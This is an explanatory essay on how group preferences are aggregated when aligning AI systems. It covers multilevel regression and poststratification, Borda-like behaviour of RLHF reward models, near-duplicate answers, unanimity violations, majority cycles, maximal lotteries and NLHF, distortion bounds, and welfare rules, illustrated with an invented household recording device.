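### Estimating local opinion from a national survey

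Suppose a developer wants a target for one town. A national survey of 2,000 people might include one or two of its residents, or none. Political scientists usually deal with this shortage of respondents using multilevel regression and poststratification, which Marbach (2026) describes in *Bounding MrP*.

The first step is to fit a model to the whole national survey. The model predicts a person's answer from traits such as age, gender and education, and often from facts about the place where the person lives. It is "multilevel", which means that the fewer respondents a group has, the more its estimate relies on data from similar groups. A town's estimate can draw on answers from people elsewhere, but if the town is unusual for reasons the model leaves out, the estimate will make it look more ordinary than it is.

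In the second step, the model predicts the average answer for each type of person in the town, such as women aged 25 to 34 with degrees. Census tables show how many of each type live there, and the town's estimate is the weighted average:

$$\theta_g = \sum_c \pi_c\, y_c.$$

Here $y_c$ is the predicted answer for people of type $c$, and $\pi_c$ is their share of the population in town $g$. In an invented example, a town council is setting up an AI assistant and wants to know how much the assistant should remember about residents, from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything).

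| Type of resident | Share of town | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45, no degree | 30% | 8 |
| Under 45, degree | 20% | 7 |
| 45 or over, no degree | 30% | 2 |
| 45 or over, degree | 20% | 3 |

The town's estimate is 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3, which comes to 5.

The shares are often harder to get than the predictions. Census offices tend not to publish detailed cross-tabulations for small areas, in order to protect privacy, and they rarely ask about the best predictors of opinion, such as party. Suppose the council knows only that half its residents are under 45 and 40% have degrees. Young graduates could then make up anywhere from 0% to 40% of the town, and the estimate could be anywhere from 4.6 to 5.4. Researchers usually fill in the missing table with an assumption, for instance that age and education are unrelated. Marbach proposes reporting the whole range instead.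 In a trial on Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to tell areas of high support from areas of low support.

No type of resident in the table gives an average answer of 5, which is a more serious problem for a collective target. The younger half want the assistant to remember a lot and the older half want it to remember little, so a setting in the middle might please hardly anyone. The town's estimate would have been the same if all four types had averaged 5. An AI model can likewise match a population overall while misrepresenting its subgroups.

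Publishing the predictions for each type would show this split between young and old, but not a split within a type, because the average can be 5 when half the people answer 0 and half answer 10. To see that, researchers have to predict what share of each type would give each answer. A yes-or-no question is easier because the average is the share who say yes, so an estimate of 50% means an even split. But the town's figure alone still doesn't show whether the young disagree with the old or whether every type is divided.

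Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, similarly criticize research on national values for using a country's average to represent a "fictitious middle" person. Their method compares the order in which each respondent ranks ten basic values with ten ideal orders, one for each value, and assigns the respondent to a matching type. Anyone who fits none of the ten well enough goes into an unclassified group. They then describe the country by the number of people of each type instead of by an average, so a large minority is still visible.

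Aligning an AI system also requires answers to many questions at once, and the standard method estimates them one at a time. If 60% of a town supports each of three rules for the council's assistant, the share that supports all three could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A council that used separate estimates to adopt the majority view on every rule wouldn't know whether most residents wanted the resulting assistant or whether everyone objected to some part of it. *Multivariate MRP* (Goplerud and Auslen, 2025) extends the method to estimate how answers to several questions are related in each place.

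## Pooling everyone's judgements into one score

Developers who train a language model on people's comparisons of answers usually put all the comparisons into one dataset and fit one reward model to it, so each answer gets a single score for everyone. They rarely estimate each group's opinions separately.

With pooled judgements, nobody has to record who made which comparison or ask anyone for a complete ranking. The reward model learns from features that answers have in common, so it can score answers that nobody has judged, to questions that nobody has asked. It also tends to favour answers that most people can accept. Halpern and colleagues explain that an answer can score well by doing reasonably well against many alternatives, even if a rival has keener supporters, while answers that split the group rank lower. That seems a sensible default for a device that five people have to live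 with.

The usual criticism of pooling is that it favours bland answers, because an answer that nobody minds can beat one that some people love and others hate. An and Du suggest that chatbots may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the formula used to fit the score, and not only because developers trained them to be safe. Optimising hard for the pooled score can narrow the range of answers further.

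### Why the fit ranks options by Borda score

An option's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn group member prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks options in the same order under three ideal conditions: developers know what share of the group prefers each option to each other one, every pair counts equally, and the fit can give each option any score, regardless of the others' scores.

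Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of the group that prefers $y$ to $z$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley–Terry curve. The fit chooses the scores $r$ that minimise

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\ln \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to $L$, so the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big] = 0.$$

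The first term in the bracket is how often the model predicts that $y$ beats $z$, and the second is how often $y$ actually beats $z$. The two must be equal on average over all of $y$'s opponents, so the model's predicted average win rate for each option equals the true one, which is the Borda score. The model can still be wrong about individual pairs.

We still need to show that a higher average win rate means a higher score. We count each option's comparison with itself as a tie, which adds half a win to every option. The predicted total for an option with score $t$ is then $\sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$, where $z$ ranges over the whole list. Every term increases with $t$, so the option with the higher Borda score also has the higher $r$.

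Developers often add a penalty on large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty adds a multiple of $r(y)$ to the predicted win rate. That term also rises with the score, so the order stays the same.

Ernst Zermelo derived the balancing equation in 1929 while studying tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the ranking result to RLHF.

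### The household's pooled score

Three of the five adults rank recording rule A (delete at once) first, B (keep for a day) second and C (keep for a month) third. The other two rank B first, C second and A third. Each cell in the table gives the share of the household that prefers the row's option to the column's.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | .6 | .6 | .6 |
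| B | .4 | – | 1 | .7 |
| C | .4 | 0 | – | .2 |

B gets the highest score, about 0.31 above A's, although three of the five prefer A. The fitted model predicts that B beats A in 58% of comparisons, when the true figure is 40%. It also predicts that B beats C in only 82% of comparisons, when everyone prefers B, and this underestimate offsets the first error. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and three options that start out equally likely, the trained model would choose B about 95% of the time.

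Without C on the list, A beats B by .6 to .4 and wins. All five adults rank C below B, so C had no prospect of winning, yet including it changed the winner. Arrow's independence condition forbids this dependence on a third option. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) contains an example with the same pattern of votes over colours, and treats the compromise's victory as a poor reflection of what the group wants.

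There is a case for the compromise, though, because B is nobody's last choice, while A is last for two people. Those two prefer even a month's storage to instant deletion, which may mean that they dislike A a good deal. But people can also rank an option last and hardly mind it.

The result also depends on which options the developer lists. A developer who never thought of keeping recordings for a month would have trained the device to delete them at once. Judges can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's score falls to .5 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives annotators this incentive to misreport.

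### Near-duplicate answers

In RLHF, people usually compare answers written by language models, which often produce the same answer in several wordings. The number of wordings that end up in the list of answers to compare depends largely on chance in sampling.

Suppose the household's list contains four wordings of "delete at once", and people have no overall preference among them. Each wording ties with the other three and beats B and C 60% of the time, so its score is (3 × .5 + .6 + .6)/5 = .54. B beats each wording 40% of the time and always beats C, so its score is (4 × .4 + 1)/5 = .52. A now wins, though nobody has changed their mind. B led before because it always beat C, and C is now a smaller part of the list.

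Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding even a near-copy of an existing answer can substantially change the scores learned by the standard fit. This could happen by accident or because somebody padded the data on purpose.

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others on the list. They treat all possible answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together, then draw points at random and assign each one to the nearest answer on the list. An answer's weight is the share of points assigned to it, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Four wordings of one answer then share roughly the weight that a single wording would have had. If A, B and C each account for a third of the space, B wins again, however many wordings of A are on the list. They prove that this weighted fit is robust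 to approximate copies.

Somebody still has to decide which answers count as close. In the household, B outscores A only if C carries more than a fifth of the total weight. If we measure distance in days, on a scale from 0 to 30, C is the nearest option for every period longer than 15.5 days, so it gets 48% of the weight and B wins. Under another measure, a day and a month might be nearly the same answer, because both involve storing people's voices. C's weight could then fall below a fifth, and A would win.

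Procaccia and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts. Their proof assumes that every judge gives similar scores to answers whose embeddings are close together. Adding "not" to an answer could break that assumption if it barely changes the embedding. The proof also assumes that the data contain every pair of answers and reflect the population's true split on each pair. No large training set comes close to meeting this requirement.

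An experiment tested the idea on answers to a single prompt, with language models standing in for human judges. Adding near-copies changed the standard fit's scores significantly more than the weighted fit's. That supports the theory, but a test on one prompt is weak evidence of how much the problem affects a full training run.

### When everyone prefers the lower-scoring answer

So far, each option's score could be set independently of the others. A real reward model has to compute every answer's score from the answer's features, using the same parameters. In the simplest version, developers use a pretrained language model's representation of an answer as the list of features and train only a final layer, which computes a weighted sum of them.

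If each option's score can be set independently, the Borda ranking always places $y$ above $z$ when everyone prefers $y$ to $z$. Anyone who ranks $z$ above some third option also ranks $y$ above it, so $y$ must have the higher score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee fails when the score is a weighted sum of features, because the best-fitting model can then give a higher score to the answer that everyone likes less. The result covers Bradley–Terry and a broad family of similar fitting methods.

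*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler example with one judge, three answers and a limit on the size of the model's weights. In a version with numbers filled in, the judge gives the first feature a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 1, and the squares of the model's weights must add up to 1.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Judge's score | Fitted score |
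|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The judge prefers U to W and W to V. Two of the three comparisons involve U, and in both the answers differ by about a full unit on the first feature. V and W differ by only a hundredth on each feature. The model gains most by putting almost all its weight on the first feature, which places W below V.

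With several judges, disagreement can have the same effect without an explicit limit. When people disagree about which of two answers is better, a large gap between the scores fits one side's judgements badly, so the fit keeps the gap small. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a finite "budget" of score differences. Frequent comparisons and comparisons between very different answers have the most influence on how the fit uses this budget, so it can override a unanimous preference between two similar answers.

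Ge and colleagues give an example with six answers in three pairs of near-copies, and two blocs of voters who disagree about almost everything. Both blocs prefer one answer to its near-copy, but the fitted scores rank the near-copy higher. Ge and colleagues prove that when scores must be weighted sums, every rule that uses only the majority's preference between each pair of answers also breaks unanimity.

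One rule that does work fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the answers that a weighted sum can put there without overriding a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most head-to-head majority wins. The rule requires the majority's preference on every pair of answers, and it assumes that a weighted sum can reproduce each voter's own ranking.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model can still violate a unanimous preference, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters. Their examples need only three voters, but the number of answers needed grows with the model, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy suspect that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can fail in the same way, but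 they haven't proved it. Because the proofs fix the model first and then construct data on which it fails, a large enough model might still respect every unanimous preference in a given dataset.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that making a model more flexible with a richer set of features lets it tell more answers apart, but can also expose more cycles in the group's preferences that no single score can fit. In the paper's tests on preferences over jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

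### Protecting unanimity during training

Hollender and Kraiczy also look for a way to keep the usual fitting method and change the comparisons instead. In the weighted-sum setting, a comparison is an arrow from one answer's features to the other's. The arrow's direction determines which voters prefer the answer it points to, and its length affects how much the comparison influences the fit.

If the arrows point evenly in all directions and have equal lengths, the fitted score provably respects every unanimous preference, provided at least two voters differ. This holds even for pairs of answers missing from the training data. If the lengths are unequal, the score can violate a unanimous preference even when the directions are even.

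Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each arrow before fitting. Evening out the directions is harder and may require collecting new comparisons. The theorem applies to a perfectly even spread, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave to later work the question of how many comparisons are needed to get close enough to one.

Majorities can still lose under these conditions, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that is a fault. If two camps want different things, strict majority rule switches the whole target from one camp's wishes to the other's as support passes 50%, while a pooled fit can produce a target somewhere in between.

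Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, change the fitting method by treating each unanimous or majority preference as a constraint, dropping some majority preferences where they form a cycle. The method allows a small correction to each answer's weighted sum so that a solution always exists. New answers have no correction, so the method also penalises the weighted sum for each preference it gets wrong without one. They also found a wrong parameter value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which they say can be corrected.

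### Hidden context and a range of scores

The methods for protecting unanimity still give each answer one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that a single score conceals too much, because people's judgements depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge was following.

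In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave the grants out. This saves most users a little reading, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

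Pooling does not cause this harm when people's disagreement follows the same pattern for every option. Suppose each person's score for an option is the group's average plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the deviations are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option, the fitted scores rank options by their average score. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition because opinions vary far more about grant information than about other content.

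No method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. In the first set of household intensities given earlier, B averages 8.8 points and A averages 6. In the second, B averages only 1.8 and A still averages 6. Both sets produce the same rankings, so the fit picks B both times, even though A has the higher average in the second.

The fit averages percentiles, so an option's Borda score is the mean of the percentiles at which the group's members place it among the alternatives. Intense feelings therefore count for less than they would in an average of raw scores. This hurts the poorer students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

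Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and predicts

$$P(y \succ z) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y) - \mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2 + s(z)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version learns a probability for each of several fixed score levels. A wide range flags an answer on which hidden context matters.

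Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a public dataset in which some judges had been asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They didn't tell the model which instruction applied to which comparison. In the first version, the answers' visible features explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two together, so the method had detected the mixture without labels.

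They next tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A cautious model scored each answer by the 1st percentile of that answer's range of scores instead of the average.

| Reward model trained on the mixed data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
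| Mean and standard deviation, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of scores made the models slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks until a more cautious aggregation rule was added. The new rule, which accounted for the improvement, gives great weight to whichever person or instruction rates an answer lowest. That makes sense for dangerous requests, but it is harder to defend for a household, where one person's strong dislike could block almost any house rule.

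The range also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. The formula treats the scores of two answers as independent, so it can't represent that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. Comparisons also reveal only differences between answers, so whether caution would help the poorer students depends on whether the model attributes the disagreement to the grant information or to the answers that leave it out.

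### How often pooling goes wrong

A developer might reply that these failures matter little in practice. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and their example is carefully constructed. Large groups are also rarely unanimous, so there are few unanimous preferences to override. There is a similar dispute over how much average satisfaction a pooled score can lose in the worst case. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF with capped rewards as a "decent utilitarian aligner".

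Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often pooled scores reverse unanimous and other majority preferences. They used rankings from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Each trial combined 500 groups. A Bradley–Terry fit with a weighted-sum score reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their own method reversed 0.44% and 1.72%, respectively.

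The fit overrode about one unanimous preference in 45. This is uncommon, but small groups have many unanimous preferences to override. The reported percentages imply that about a quarter of the preferences in the data were unanimous, so the claim that full agreement is rare doesn't hold for household-sized groups.

Overridden majorities were ten times as common. Some of them are expected, because Borda scores override majorities by design, as they did with the five adults. Nasipuri and colleagues' low figure shows that a weighted sum could have respected nearly all the majorities. But they counted reversals on the same rankings they had used for fitting, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better on new statements. Developers also often train the features along with the final layer, which lets a reward model fit people's preferences more closely than it could in this test.

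A developer could check its reward model by asking several people to judge the same pairs and counting how often the model contradicts all of them.

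## Following the majority, or drawing lots

Option B (keep recordings for a day) had the best pooled score, although three of the five adults prefer A (delete them immediately). In head-to-head votes, A would beat both B and C (keep them for a month) by three votes to two. An option that beats every other option head-to-head is called the Condorcet winner.

A wins whether or not C is on the list, because C doesn't affect how people vote between A and B. Majority voting also gives each member one vote, and nobody has to judge whether one person's dislike of storage is stronger than another person's wish for it. Even the losers can check the result by counting hands, whereas they couldn't check a reward model themselves.

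### Majority votes as training labels

Developers can get close to majority rule with the usual training method by asking several people to judge each pair of answers, recording only which answer the majority preferred, and fitting the reward model to those labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this deliberately and treat the outvoted judgements as noise.

The fitted scores still follow average win rates, as they do with the Borda score, but the majority's choice in each pair now counts as a full win. In the household, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the ranking is A, B, C, whereas pooling gave B, A, C. Ranking options by the number of majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule.

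These labels don't record the margins, so a three-to-two vote looks the same as a five-to-nil vote. When the majorities rank all the options consistently, as they do here, widening the gaps between scores can always improve the fit, so the scores grow without limit unless developers penalise large ones. The trained model may then pick A as reliably as if the household were unanimous. The method also needs several judges for each pair, which most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons didn't have.

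### When majorities run in a circle

Suppose a household has three members. One ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. The third thinks recordings are worth keeping for a month or not at all, and ranks the options C, A, B. Two members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every option loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner, and the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie.

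No set of scores for the three options can match these majorities. Dong and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry fit would need a score gap of ln 2 at each step, but the gaps around a circle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three options the same score, so the choice depends on which option the starting model was already most likely to produce.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair of answers is tied, a score can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no circle. They also prove that any longer circle contains a circle of three, so a developer only has to check triples of answers.

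One way to deal with a circle is to draw lots. Let the margin $M(x,y)$ be the share of the group that prefers $x$ to $y$, minus the share that prefers $y$ to $x$. A lottery $p$ gives each option $x$ a probability $p(x)$. It is a maximal lottery if no option beats it on average:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every option } y.$$

No other lottery can beat it either, since a lottery's result is an average of its options' results. In the household of three, every margin is 1/3 in one direction or the other, so the conditions are:

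- against A: $(p_C - p_B)/3 \ge 0$
- against B: $(p_A - p_C)/3 \ge 0$
- against C: $(p_B - p_A)/3 \ge 0$

Together they require $p_C \ge p_B \ge p_A \ge p_C$, so all three probabilities must be one third.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it, so the five adults would always get A. The lottery therefore preserves minority preferences only when majority preferences form a cycle, although Liu and colleagues present it as a way to preserve them. In one of their examples, an answer beats its three rivals with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The lottery gives that answer a probability of 1, even though nearly half the group prefers each rival to it.

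### Training a model towards the lottery

A language model can write too many different answers for anyone to list them and solve for the lottery. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed a training method that approaches the lottery step by step. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first to the second. The preference model can represent preferences that form a circle because it doesn't score answers individually.

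Training is then a game between two versions of the language model. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and the preference model estimates which one people would prefer. The version in training learns to write answers that win more often. Its goal is the policy $\pi$ that does best against its toughest opponent $\pi'$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by changing its own, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With one prompt, a finite list of answers and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery. The main algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a blend of the current model and the starting model as the opponent, so developers don't have to store every earlier version.

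Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference from RLHF with three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three answers probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. A model that fully optimises a pooled score gives one answer every time, but switches to another if the smallest type grows to just over a third.

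The preference model also depends less on which answers the developers chose to compare, because it evaluates each pair directly. But the experiments provide little evidence about divided groups, because Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used another language model to judge the summaries.

Drawing lots again for each answer makes sense for a chatbot that suggests dinner, but less sense for a rule about how long a device keeps recordings, because nobody wants Monday's conversations kept for a month and Tuesday's deleted at once. The household would have to draw once and keep the result, which would give one member their first choice and another their last.

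### How common circles are

Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three judges, the chance of having no circle shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows. The chance of a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero, but more slowly. With three judges, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, so quadrupling the number of answers halves it.

Dong and colleagues cite this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but Liu and colleagues hold the number of judges fixed. In Liu and colleagues' model, every answer $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$, and each judge independently builds a ranking by drawing answers one at a time, with chances proportional to the weights. A judge therefore prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, the Bradley–Terry formula. In a large enough group, most people would prefer whichever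 answer has the higher weight, so there would be no circle unless some weights were equal. The circles in the theorem come from small panels, where three or five random rankings can easily clash, so adding annotators would tend to remove them.

The weights must also stay within fixed limits, so no answer can be overwhelmingly better than the rest. All the judges share the same weights, so the model leaves out blocs of people who want opposite things, which are the most likely source of circles that persist in a large population. When Liu and colleagues tried random mixes of the six possible rankings of three options, about 6% of the mixes produced a circle.

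Circles are rare in public elections. Todd and Volić (*BallotRank*, 2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian ones, but in only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free internet voting service. The public elections typically had thousands of voters and five to seven candidates. The online polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options.

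That contrast fits the theorem, since small groups with many options are less likely to have a Condorcet winner, but ties account for some of the difference. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86% of a large collection of rankings, which includes sports seasons as well as votes. Another 8% had an option that tied with at least one other but lost to none. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to at least one other.

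Majority preferences formed a circle in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a circle of three, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Under this lottery, Hutchinson would have had a 62% chance of winning, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%, although Resnick had the most first-choice votes. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), this was the first documented ranked-choice election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank every candidate.

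Collecting a few judgements on many answers to each prompt, as a developer might, resembles the online polls more than the public elections. Many of the resulting circles would probably involve answers of nearly equal quality, so it would hardly matter which one the model gave. Circles over house rules would matter more, but they arise only when some people have unusual rankings, like the member who wants a month's storage or none. Black's result rules out circles when nobody has such a ranking and the number of voters is odd.

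### How much satisfaction each rule can lose

Majority rule doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so it can pick the worse option. For the five adults, majority rule picks A and the pooled score picks B under both sets of intensities, but the better option differs between the sets, so each rule makes the worse choice once.

Distortion measures such losses. It is the best attainable average welfare divided by the average welfare a rule achieves, in the worst case over all the preferences people might have. On these two sets alone, the worst ratio of average points is 8.8/6, or about 1.5, for majority rule and 6/1.8, or about 3.3, for the pooled score. If people always vote for what they prefer, majority rule's distortion has no upper limit. Suppose three adults get 0.01 from A and nothing from B, while the other two get nothing from A and 1 from B. A wins with an average of 0.006, when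 B would have given 0.4, and the ratio grows without limit as the 0.01 shrinks toward zero.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get a finite limit by assuming that people choose with some randomness. Each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and they prefer $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. When it is low, people with weak preferences choose almost at random and people with strong ones choose more reliably, so the vote shares carry some information about how strong the preferences are. When $\beta$ is very high, everyone picks their favourite however slight the preference, and the vote shares lose this information, which is why the guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently.

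With plenty of data, the distortion of the maximal lottery is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person judges only one pair, no rule can guarantee a better ratio than this for every number of options. For pooled scores they prove an upper limit equal to the square of that expression, and show that the true figure is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large.

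| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a perfect answer over a worthless one | Distortion of the maximal lottery | Upper limit for pooled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

It isn't clear which row describes real judges. Survey respondents changed their answer 23% of the time when a question was repeated, which fits the formula if $\beta$ times the utility gap is about 1.9. If a typical gap is half the scale, $\beta$ would be about 4, but that is a rough guess from surveys on other subjects.

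The proof for the lottery is short. Nothing beats the lottery on average, including the option with the highest welfare. The choice curve is steepest where two utilities are equal, with a slope of $L = 1/4$ per unit of $\beta$, and flattens as the gap grows, so its average slope out to the largest possible gap is a smaller number, $\ell$. A person's chance of preferring $x$ to $y$ therefore exceeds one half by at most $\beta\,(L\,u(x) - \ell\,u(y))$. Averaging this over the group, with the lottery as $x$ and the best option as $y$, gives

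$$0 \le L \cdot W(\text{lottery}) - \ell \cdot W(\text{best}),$$

where $W$ is average welfare. The best option is thus at most $L/\ell$ times as good as the lottery, and $L/\ell$ is the expression above.

An example with a small, intense minority shows why no rule can do better. Suppose $\beta$ is 5 and 1% of people get a welfare of 1 from a special answer and nothing from the others. Everybody else gets nothing from the special answer and about 0.004 from each of the others. Every comparison then splits 50-50, so no rule can identify the special answer from the data, although its average welfare is 2.5 times as high.

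The gap between the methods can widen when developers penalise drift from the starting model. NLHF keeps the same guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues show this with a case in which judges mostly compare each of two answers with a third that the starting model almost never writes. RLHF's scores fit those comparisons well but rank the first two answers in the wrong order, and the trained model can effectively produce only those two. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does as badly when the compared answers come from the starting model.

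### Members who always lose

A method that serves a population well on average can still serve some people badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that NLHF's guarantee covers the population as a whole and not the groups within it. They tested this by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They then used NLHF to choose a single lottery over the coffees for everybody, and checked how well it served six overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home.

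The lottery raised average welfare compared with serving the coffees at random, but lowered it for several groups. The best lottery for the worst-served group would have given its members 1.28 times as much welfare. This ratio was lower, and therefore better, for random serving (1.12) and for a method that gave different groups different lotteries (1.08). Brodkey and colleagues picked the groups after looking at some of the data, and deliberately included some with unusual tastes. The simulated drinkers always chose the coffee they had rated higher. The theory sets no limit on the loss when people choose this way, so a ratio of 1.28 suggests that losses in ordinary data are much smaller than in the worst case.

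Losing one vote is easier to accept if you win others. If the five adults' views on each question were independent coin tosses, each of them would be on the winning side 69% of the time. But if the same three always outvote the other two, those two never win, and a maximal lottery doesn't help them because every vote has a Condorcet winner. Following a randomly chosen member on each question would let the two win 40% of the time on average. A developer who uses majority rule could at least record how often each member loses.

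### Counting households or counting people

"One member, one vote" leaves open who the members are. Suppose three households of three people share a building, and its entrance camera needs a single rule, X or Y.

| | Prefer X | Prefer Y | Household's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 | 2 | 1 | X |
| Household 2 | 2 | 1 | X |
| Household 3 | 0 | 3 | Y |
| Total people | 4 | 5 | |

X wins by two households to one, even though five of the nine people prefer Y. Counting by household ignores the size of each majority, so the third household's unanimous vote for Y counts the same as a two-to-one vote. With many households of three, X could win with the support of just over a third of the people, by taking just over half the households two to one and getting no votes in the rest.

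Three households of three give conflicting results only if one is unanimous and the other two split two to one the other way. If the public is evenly divided, households are independent and a share $s$ of them split, the probability of this is $\tfrac{3}{4}(1-s)s^2$. That is roughly 7% if 40% of households split, the share estimated from the British referendum, and 2% if 20% do, the share estimated from the general election.

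Counting people seems a better default than counting households, because much of the case for majority rule is that it treats members equally. Counting households would stop a large family from outvoting two neighbors who each live alone, which may be fair when each home pays an equal share of the camera's cost. A company may count households without deciding to, because a home device often has one account. Whoever set up the device then votes for everyone who lives there, and may be the only one of them who prefers X.

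## Maximising members' welfare, and the weight each member gets

In the first set of household intensities, majority rule picks instant deletion (A) over a day's storage (B). Three people gain 2 points each and the other two lose 10 each, which is hard to defend to anyone who knows the numbers. Another view is that the target should depend on how well each member fares.

There are several ways to turn members' welfare into one score for each option:

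- The sum adds everyone's welfare with equal weight.
- Nash welfare multiplies it. The name comes from John Nash, whose solution to bargaining problems maximises the product of the parties' gains.
- The worst-off rule looks only at the member who does worst.

| | A: delete at once | B: keep for a day | C: keep for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, sum | 30 | 44 | 8 |
| Set 1, product | 0 | 51,200 | 0 |
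| Set 1, worst-off member | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Set 2, sum | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| Set 2, product | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Set 2, worst-off member | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B wins under all three rules in set 1. In set 2, A wins under the sum by 30 to 9, while B still wins under the product and the worst-off rule. Each of the five adults ranks the options the same way in both sets, so a developer who has only the rankings can't tell which option has the larger sum.

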